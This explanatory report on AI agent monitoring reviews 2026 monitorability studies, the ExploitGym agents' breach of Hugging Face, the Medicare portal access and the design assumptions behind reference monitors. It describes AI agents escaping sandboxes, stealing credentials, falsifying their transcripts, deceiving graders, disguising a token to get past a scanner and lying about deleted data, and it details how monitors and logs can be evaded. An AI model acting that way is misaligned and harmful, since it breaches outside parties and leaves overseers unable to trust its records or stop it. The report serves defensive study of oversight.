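OpenAI also told Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's own systems and hide it from the monitors. A sensitive monitor with access to the full record caught nearly every successful attempt. The production system did less well because it sometimes gave the problem too low a priority to page the security team. In those cases, the problem may have been a slow response more than a failure to detect the sabotage, though the result is the same if the action takes effect at once.

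OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but that its monitorability has decreased. OpenAI stresses that the worrying results come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

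The argument from necessity is reassuring only for tasks that models can't do without writing out their reasoning, and the number of tasks they can do without it is growing. AISI used maths problems to measure what models can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. These results may not carry over to planning to sabotage a company, which might involve more looking around and less calculation.

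AISI also tested a monitor that checks a model's actions but not its reasoning, using models that tried to escape a simulated sandbox. In the weakest version, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

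In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI report behind these figures, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In May, Taylor had written as a personal view that overseers could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, but that overseers might be "playing on easy-mode". In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better base models and some design changes improve reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but similarly expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

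### When the model recognises the test

A clean test is evidence about deployment only if a faulty model would have shown the fault in the test. The same condition applies to a silent monitor. A test can fail to meet this condition because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Suppose the company tests its agent with a $9,000 refund to "Test Customer 1", and the agent holds the payment and asks for confirmation. It may have recognised the test but would have done the same with a real customer, or it may have asked only because it recognised the test. An agent that recognised the test could instead pay at once, since no real money is involved. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that, in general, recognising a test can make a model look better or worse than it is.

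Most published figures measure whether models recognise that they are being tested. In an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, but that rise alone doesn't establish that the model behaved differently as a result. Apollo's figures for a near-final version of Astra also measure recognition. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo judged that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, partly because of Astra's awareness of being evaluated and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

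These rates count only what a model writes, so if its reasoning has become less informative in general, a low rate may mean that it has stopped mentioning tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked at activations and found that a simple probe could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the models represent the two kinds of prompt differently, but it does not show whether they use that difference. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that there is still no reliable mapping between what a model represents about its situation, what it writes about it and how it then acts.

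Even if a model often mentions being tested during safety tests, that rate needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for the language model Beam and finds similar rates, except in tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's training). In those tests, the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which may be useful behaviour in ordinary use too.

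Showing that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test requires changing that recognition while keeping the rest of the test the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic gives two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with a real request.

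A model can also detect a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detecting a test, changing behaviour and responding to attempts to control the effect can diverge substantially. AISI doesn't yet know how these are linked in Astra. In simulated security exercises that didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and its reasoning often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. AISI cautions that in earlier security incidents, other models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before acting outside their limits.

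### Reading the activations

If a model writes less about its plans, overseers might look for them in its activations using a probe, a readout trained on examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents probes as a promising alternative to monitors that read text, which add delay and cost, but the probes it describes are meant to detect misuse by users.

Probes are more accurate for some concepts than others. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) trained probes for six concepts and tested them on data from a different source. Their AUC ranged from 0.71 for deceptiveness, which overseers would most like to detect, to 0.97. If the scores of deceptive and honest text followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.71 would mean catching only about 6% of deceptive text at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 63% for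 an AUC of 0.97. If the weaker probe raised no alarm, a 1% risk would fall only to 0.95%. Like planted cases, probes also require someone to supply examples of what they should find. There is no reason to expect a deception probe to flag an agent that honestly believes live orders are test data.

A probe would be more valuable if it still worked when a model's text no longer showed the risk. The same study is mildly encouraging on this point. It tested whether models could push a probe's reading up or down over repeated turns. Only Qwen3.5-27B could, from the sixth turn on and only without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, no model had a lasting effect. These were open models, and the result may not hold for a model as capable as Astra.

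Other evidence suggests that the two channels are connected. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that makes a model's reasoning more informative about its answer. On three safety benchmarks, this training improved predictions both by monitors that read the reasoning and by probes of the activations. This suggests that a change in training can affect both channels at once, and perhaps make both worse, so it would be a mistake to multiply their miss rates as if they were independent. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating for Astra's successors.

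### Fewer warning signs, for better or worse

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Sol and Astra. Its monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. Astra may be better aligned, but the monitor may also have missed more of its problems, because OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought and Astra's reveals less. Ignoring false alarms, the two models would have had the same number of serious problems if the monitor's sensitivity on Astra were 47% (34/73) of its sensitivity on Sol. For example, if it caught 90% of Sol's problems, the totals would be equal if it caught 42% of Astra's.

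Tests that measure outcomes make it unlikely that the whole improvement comes from Astra writing less in its reasoning. In simulated office work with the instructions users get by default, the share of runs that led to outcomes such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. After an automated reviewer had blocked a command, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Writing less can't have produced these results, but Astra recognising the tests could partly explain them.

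OpenAI checked whether the models recognised the replayed tasks as tests. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This helps, but it removes only awareness that the model wrote down, and the flags still depend on the same text. In a second check, which doesn't rely on the model's reasoning, a judge compared each replay with the original session. The judge took Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

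The most plausible reading is that Astra is both better behaved and harder to see into, and that the true improvement is uncertain in size. Several kinds of evidence would show how much of a fall comes from each cause:

| Evidence | If the model is better aligned | If the problems are less visible |
|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the new model's own records | The monitor catches as many as before | The monitor catches fewer |
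| Longer reasoning on the same tasks | Few new warning signs | Warning signs return |
| Suppressing recognition of the test, or making the test more realistic | Behaviour hardly changes | Misbehaviour increases |
| Probes of activations with known sensitivity | Fewer signs there too | Signs remain while the text looks clean |
| Harm that outsiders or database audits find | Falls along with the alerts | Falls less than the alerts, or not at all |

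No row is decisive on its own. Longer reasoning might improve the model's behaviour as well as make it easier to observe, and suppressing a representation can affect more than the model's ability to recognise tests. Complaints and audits come late, often after the point of no return, but they don't depend on what the model writes or on how it behaves when it recognises a test.

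## How the agent incidents of 2026 were detected

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI learned a week later that the intruders were its own agents, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials (passwords and access keys) that turned out to come from the same attack.

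OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack vulnerable software, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found each other through a server that supplied software packages, used it as a message board and got onto the internet. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents had received tasks with no solution, and the researchers think the agents attacked mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked.

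### How Hugging Face noticed

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the first theft of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 16:07 agents were running their own commands there, and within another 13 hours they had administrative access to several clusters of servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort the signals from its security tools, and that correlating these signals revealed the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises a longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July. According to this summary, several tools produced signals, but the alerts didn't get the priority they deserved, and nobody combined them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation came only near the end of the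 attack.

The signals existed, but Hugging Face read them too late to prevent most of the damage. About 94% of the roughly 17,600 actions it reconstructed, which include the agents' preparations elsewhere, happened before 13 July, when its security team cut network access. The last action came at 14:14 UTC that day, nearly 58 hours after the first theft. By then, agents had copied private code and collected credentials for many internal systems, though Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

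Something other than the network cut may have helped end the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity wound down after many agents' runs terminated on 12 July, but they don't know why so many stopped at once. OpenAI's timeline lists no action by its staff against the agents between 8 and 18 July.

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to commercial language models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used an open model on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. The logs contained the evidence, but a monitor that looked for readable passwords would have missed most of it.

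When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It did so again on 20 July, about credentials it had found while investigating a different problem. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI realised that they might be investigating the same incident only when the two companies compared records. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

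### Signs at OpenAI before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company's technical report gives the dates:

| Date | Sign | Response | Time before the first theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package server | None reported | 82 days |
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | None reported | 46 days |
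| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning of the internal network | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue | 14 days |
| 5 July | The package server has crashed under the agents' traffic | Staff rebuild the server and revoke credentials, and tests resume on 7 July | 5 days |

The file of 20 April is the only one of these signs that nobody seems to have read at the time. The alert of 27 June reached people who could stop the run. They correctly identified its source and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The breach was still two weeks away, so they could have spent several days deciding what to do and an intervention would still have taken effect before the point of no return. A faster monitor would not have helped, because the staff read the alert in time but judged it less serious than it was.

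OpenAI's report also says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but that information had not reached the leaders who needed it. This is a plainer case of the fragmented cues that Gaube and colleagues describe.

The response of 5 July was the most forceful of the four, and it happened partly by accident. The agents had held administrator rights on the server for a little over eight days when their traffic brought it down, and staff discovered the takeover while restoring it. If the agents had sent fewer messages, the server might have stayed up and the takeover might have continued unnoticed.

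Halting the one run on 27 June probably wouldn't have prevented the breach, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched later. Suspending the whole test until somebody understood the message board would have stopped them. The sighting in May may have been an even better opportunity to act. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which reconstructs the events from a conference talk by OpenAI, dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June, 16 days after the sighting. According to OpenAI's report, the agents that set up a new message board in July had been trained while the first one was open. Closing the first board in May might have kept the model from learning the habit, though OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels during training too.

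### Reasoning that nobody was reading

The agents' chains of thought contained much clearer evidence than the network alerts. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board. OpenAI found that the models also reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the automated graders. But its monitoring of reasoning had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, not on research workloads such as this test, so this evidence went unread.

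OpenAI claims that its current monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI did the check itself, on a case it already knew, after using hindsight to improve its detection of this behaviour. OpenAI also reports that the automated reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either monitor.

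A day's warning is enough only if the person who gets the page stops the run, which did not happen on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff pause a run unless they can clear a serious alert as a false positive within 30 minutes. The run is therefore paused by default when staff are unsure, which addresses the June failure more directly than a better monitor would. The procedure still depends on what counts as a false positive. The scanning on 27 June was real, and the staff knew it. If the term also covers real events that staff consider harmless, they could clear the same alert again.

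A monitor could also have used the agents' tasks to decide where to look. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A team without time to read every transcript could have started with those from the unsolved tasks. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, but even before an attack, a developer can find out which tasks its models never solve.

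Almost everything known about when OpenAI noticed these signs comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues describe a slightly wider agreed period that began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it is of little use for checking who at OpenAI knew about it. The dates in OpenAI's account are embarrassing to the company, though, so it is less likely to have invented them.

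The records themselves may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a separate record of the same actions.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

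The alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents had nothing to do with Hugging Face. On 13 July, agents had taken over the rebuilt package server. Six days later, on Sunday 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with it, and OpenAI's timeline shows what happened next:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from a store of credentials |
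| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the test they had been set |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the runs |

The detection delay was about six days, and the reaction time was five hours and 34 minutes. Some of the agents had finished their task before staff began to stop the runs. The 956 secrets included credentials for sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a slow reaction could have left the company unable to see what happened next. If staff had followed the new procedure, they would have paused the runs at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

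OpenAI still had more to shut down after it began stopping the runs. It blocked new launches of the test by 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed earlier.

The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on weekends, as did the first two days of the attack on Hugging Face. This may be a coincidence, but agents run on weekends too, so a company with few staff working then should expect roughly two sevenths of its problems to start when it is slowest to respond.

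### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report based on Reuters, says the agent was researching government spending on health. The portal held aggregate figures on the use of medical services, not patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system had repeatedly denied the agent access and the agent had kept looking for another way in.

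Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in November to reconstruct who knew what. OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, on 10 September, and someone there saw the email the next day.

The agency therefore learned of the access about 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to detect it and then at least 29 days to disclose it. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because the second was a decision to wait. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the response "not good enough" and said it was better to inform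 people even with partial information.

Checking first has some merit, since a false report of a breach also wastes the recipient's time and money. But OpenAI had reported problems much faster in July. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and it reported the first flaw in the package server to the software's maker the day after it opened its investigation. In both cases it had practical reasons to hurry, because it needed stolen credentials cancelled and a vulnerability in its own systems fixed, whereas it needed nothing from Services Australia.

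An earlier email would have given the agency another month to close the gap and check its other systems, although by August nobody could have taken back what the agent had read in June.

OpenAI's evidence of the access went unread for up to 55 days. Each refusal at the portal was a possible signal, but public websites refuse many requests, so a few more may not have stood out. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

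### The incidents side by side

The table separates the events at OpenAI from the breach of Hugging Face, because different people noticed them at different times.

| Incident | Start | First recorded trace | First to notice | When OpenAI knew | Notice to those affected | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board at OpenAI | 12 May | 20 April, first file on the server | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | About 26 May | Unknown | OpenAI took the server offline, 5 July |
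| Takeover of the package server | 26 June | 26 June | A security tool, 27 June | 27 June as scanning, 5 July as a takeover | Maker of the server software, 6 July | OpenAI took the server offline, 5 July |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 July, agents back on the internet | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Many runs terminated, 12 July; Hugging Face cut network access, 13 July |
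| Second takeover at OpenAI | 13 July | 13 July | A security tool, 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the runs from 19 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | OpenAI, by 12 August | By 12 August | 10 September | Unknown |

The incident in the first row also had consequences outside OpenAI. On 26 May, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create files and programs on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but both targeted the same platform. In May, an OpenAI team, not Hugging Face, had seen agents reaching the internet.

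Other developers besides OpenAI have had such cases. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its models, during evaluations that went back to April. bzh.life mentions that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The time between a breach and its disclosure includes both how long the developer took to notice the breach and how long it then waited to disclose it, and the two dates don't show how long each took. If one of Anthropic's breaches happened in April and the company disclosed it on 30 July, at least three months passed, but the company could have noticed the breach at once and waited to disclose it, or noticed it only on 29 July.

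### Where a check held or somebody stopped a run

Some controls worked without anyone noticing an attack. During the breach of Hugging Face, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a server's temporary credentials and tried to use them to read further secrets, but the request failed because the credentials didn't carry that permission. Elsewhere in the same network, a configuration error had given a shared account full administrative rights, and agents that stole its credential got access to several clusters at once. In both cases, the outcome depended on permissions that somebody had set long before the attack.

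OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July also worked, but only briefly. On 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed. An agent succeeded at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the server had come back online. The failed attempts showed that agents were still trying to get through. A team that treated a blocked attempt as a reason to investigate would have had almost five days to do so before the first theft from Hugging Face.

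The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September and that OpenAI halted the affected run. How much such a halt prevents depends on how long the agent had been online and what it had done by then.

### Incidents that nobody has found

The table cannot be used to calculate how often monitoring works, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed. It would list the same five incidents whether people had detected half of all incidents in the period, with five others unnoticed, or 1%, with 495 others unnoticed.

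The table also makes detection look faster than it is, because recent incidents with long delays have not been found yet. Suppose that ten incidents start every month from January to September, and that people notice half of them after one month and the other half after a year. A table drawn up at the end of October would contain 45 incidents with an average delay of one month. It would omit the other 45, which bring the true average to six and a half months.

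Some kinds of incident are also more likely to appear in the table than others. People noticed the message board because it crashed a server, and Hugging Face had its own security analysts and published what they found about the attack on it. But for 12 weeks, the agency did not know about a quiet visit to its statistics portal.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard developers look. By early October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to help review some 50 petabytes of data on its agents' past activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and confirmed that its agents accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age. The count can keep rising even if no agent misbehaves again, and a developer that never looked would have fewer incidents on record. Anthropic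 told the same inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government sites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

Claims about which incident came first may change, because further searches of logs could turn up an older case. bzh.life describes Google's case in May as the first known one in which a model broke out of a controlled test into real systems, but Anthropic's evaluations go back to April.

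METR has described the access outside researchers would need to measure how often similar incidents happened during training. According to The Decoder, this includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run automated classifiers over the training data. Such a search would produce a better count than waiting for victims to complain, but it would still miss incidents the classifiers fail to detect.

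Researchers could partly estimate how often affected organisations detect such incidents by asking each one that OpenAI has contacted whether it had already noticed the agents' activity. Hugging Face had noticed, while Services Australia apparently had not. If 20 of 100 said yes, the organisations' sensitivity, meaning the share of incidents they detected themselves, would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13% to 29%. The estimate would apply only to incidents that left traces in OpenAI's records. Estimating OpenAI's own sensitivity requires starting from incidents that outsiders discovered and counting how many OpenAI already knew about. The July breach is one such incident, and OpenAI did not know about it.

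## What agent security designs assume about monitoring

A typical security design for an agent combines several controls, so that each can stop some of what the others let through. At the company, the agent's permissions let it pay refunds and correct orders but not drop tables. A sandbox confines its programs to one virtual machine that can contact only a few hosts. A gate holds each command until it passes a check, and logs record the command and its effects. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads those logs while the agent works. If the monitor raises an alert, a human reviewer decides whether the agent may continue. If the reviewer says no, a stop mechanism ends the run and revokes the agent's credentials.

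The permissions and the sandbox work even if nobody can see what the agent does, but the later controls work only if they receive the right evidence. According to The Indian Express, METR described a simple monitor that checks each proposed action and pauses the run for human review if the action looks harmful. METR also listed ways this can fail: a harmful action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection, or the human reviewer may wrongly clear it.

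### The reference monitor

The gate comes from an idea in computer security that is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed it to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them might be malicious, and many could write their own programs. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against what the program's user is authorised to do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

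1. The system must always invoke it.
2. Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests to establish that it is correct.

The third requirement was a response to operating systems of 100,000 instructions or more, which Anderson considered virtually impossible to validate.

Whether an AI monitor meets the first requirement depends on the software around it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a program that intercepts the system calls of an agent's tools before the operating system carries them out, so a refused call never takes effect. A fixed profile settles the clear cases, and a language model evaluates the rest based on whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it.

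Tampering is harder to rule out. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a language model to judge the agent's actions. Both judges read text that the agent wrote, and Codex CLI's judge also reads the agent's justification and stores its verdict in a file that the agent can change. A persuasive explanation can change a language model's verdict, but it makes no difference to Anderson's mechanism, which only looks up a request in a list of authorisations. Li and colleagues didn't try to get a judge to approve something harmful, so their results don't show how often that would work.

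An AI monitor fails the third requirement because it has billions of parameters, and nobody can work out from them what it will decide. Tests with planted cases can measure a rate, like the 89% for Anthropic's classifier, but they can't provide proof. The program that holds each action until the verdict arrives can be small, though. When Li and colleagues fed the two judging systems five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty message or a dropped connection, the systems blocked the action in all ten combinations, after one to three minutes of retries. A good design can therefore nearly guarantee that no action runs without a verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

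According to Li and colleagues, rules in the agent's own prompt meet none of the three requirements. Yue's instruction to do nothing without her approval was such a rule.

The company's design makes seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Every consequential action passes a recorded point | The gate, the logs and everyone who reads them |
| The agent cannot alter the record | The monitor, the reviewer and any later audit |
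| Harm shows within the unit that the monitor watches | The verdicts of the gate and the monitor |
| Permitted tools serve permitted ends | The permissions and the sandbox |
| The monitor does not fail from the same cause as the agent | The benefit of a second layer |
| Someone owns the alert | The reviewer's decision |
| A stop reaches every running copy | Every intervention |

### Every action passes a recorded point

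This assumption fails when an agent can do the same thing another way. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the agent's working folder, but the check covers only that tool. In each of five runs where the task called for such a write, the model wrote the file with another tool, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. The model didn't need a harmful aim to do this, since it had a task to finish and another tool that worked. Codex CLI's default mode confines the whole process, so the limit applies whichever tool the agent uses.

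Checking the assumption requires listing the routes and testing each one. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that puts checks inside an operating system for agents, withdrew an earlier claim that all 123 routes from agent to system passed a check. A program that enumerated the routes had found 59, of which 43 passed one. This count covers only routes that take effect immediately, so it leaves out actions that the agent schedules for later.

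### The agent cannot alter the record

A coding agent's transcript is often a file that the agent's own tools can change, whereas an ordinary program can't edit the operating system's audit log. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their transcripts in their most permissive mode. When resuming a session, all three agents in the study also loaded a forged entry as if the user had written it, in eight of eight runs each. A false record can therefore mislead the agent as well as its overseers.

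Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that about one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter their records. Wijk and colleagues' figure of 7% is the share of transcripts that contained falsified parts, so both numbers can be right.

The remedy is to send a second copy of each log entry to a place the agent has no credentials for, and to compare the copies. An American guide to handling agent incidents, published in October 2026, recommends tamper-resistant logs, trusted timestamps and records of actions that controls blocked, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic news summary. But protecting an entry doesn't make it true. If the agent deletes live orders and writes "removed test data", a tamper-proof log will preserve that mistake.

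### Harm that no single step shows

In 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin used a coding agent from Replit to build a software prototype on a database of business contacts. He wrote his most important limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 user records and falsely told him that nobody could recover the data. Huang, who takes the story from Fortune, argues that each of the agent's steps was plausible by itself and that none triggered a hard stop. Lemkin had authorised a task, but the agent chose the operations, and the system never checked whether he would have approved the whole sequence.

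The deletion fits this account less well than the rest. Losing 1,206 real records is alarming whatever came before it, so a gate that held large deletions could have stopped it if the agent removed the records together. The invented records fit better because adding records is normal when building a database, and these additions look suspicious only next to the deletion. If both changes were in one table, a check that only counted records would have shown an apparently normal net gain of 2,794.

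A monitor can take earlier steps into account by keeping a running state. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that intercepts each proposed tool call $t_k$ and works out the state that would follow from the present state $s_k$:

$$s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$$

If the monitor's policy allows the new state, the call runs. Otherwise the monitor blocks the call, keeps the old state and returns the reason to the agent. Suppose the company's gate allows up to 100 deletions per command and the agent deletes 50 orders at a time. A gate that checks each command separately will pass all 80 commands needed to delete 4,000 orders. If the state is the total number of deletions in the session and the policy caps it at 400, the monitor passes eight commands and blocks the ninth.

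This works only for sequences somebody has thought of. In response to the breach of the Medicare portal, Arora suggests a rule that would raise an alert for one such sequence, when an agent is refused access and then tries another way in.

OpenAI has a language model read the whole sequence instead. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, its internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on the public code site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted them there. In another, a scanner blocked a request because it contained an access token. The model disguised the token and said in its comments and its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. The disguised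 request might look harmless by itself, but not to someone who had also read the first request and the comments.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the entire run so far. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit the user set or a safety boundary, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alert was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures with its new safeguards, the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

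That is encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its misbehaviour in the replays. The severity ratings are also lenient. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A monitor that misses such a command may also miss one that doesn't time out. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the same day it realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face from a test that its monitoring didn't cover.

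Harm can also be spread across agents. If fifty copies of the company's agent each delete 20 orders a minute, every copy stays far below the counter's limit of 400, but together they delete 1,000 a minute. The company can fix this by counting deletions per database instead of per agent. In the July attack, the scale of the agents' cooperation was visible only across the group. Some agents did look suspicious individually, contrary to what Arora says, because they wrote openly about deceiving their graders.

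### Records that no single firm holds

*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents take on new customers by verifying identities, fetching credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Several firms each hold some of the records of this work and don't share them.

Suppose the agents reject an applicant because they fetched the credit history of somebody with the same name. The credit bureau's log shows an ordinary request, and the identity service's log shows a successful check. The model's provider may hold the reasoning that connected these two steps, while the bank's record contains only "rejected: poor credit". Every log is accurate, but nobody can find the mix-up without comparing them.

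*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk doesn't reach the firm that uses an AI system. A supplier may keep the knowledge confidential, a supplier may not know that it created the risk, or the risk may arise only when the suppliers' technologies interact. In the third case, better disclosure by each supplier would not be enough.

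The bank could test how much it can see by sending an invented applicant with a known problem through the whole chain, then trying to reconstruct the decision from the records it can obtain. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for agents' records, covering the models, tools and data involved. This would make records easier to combine, but the firms would still have to agree to hand them over.

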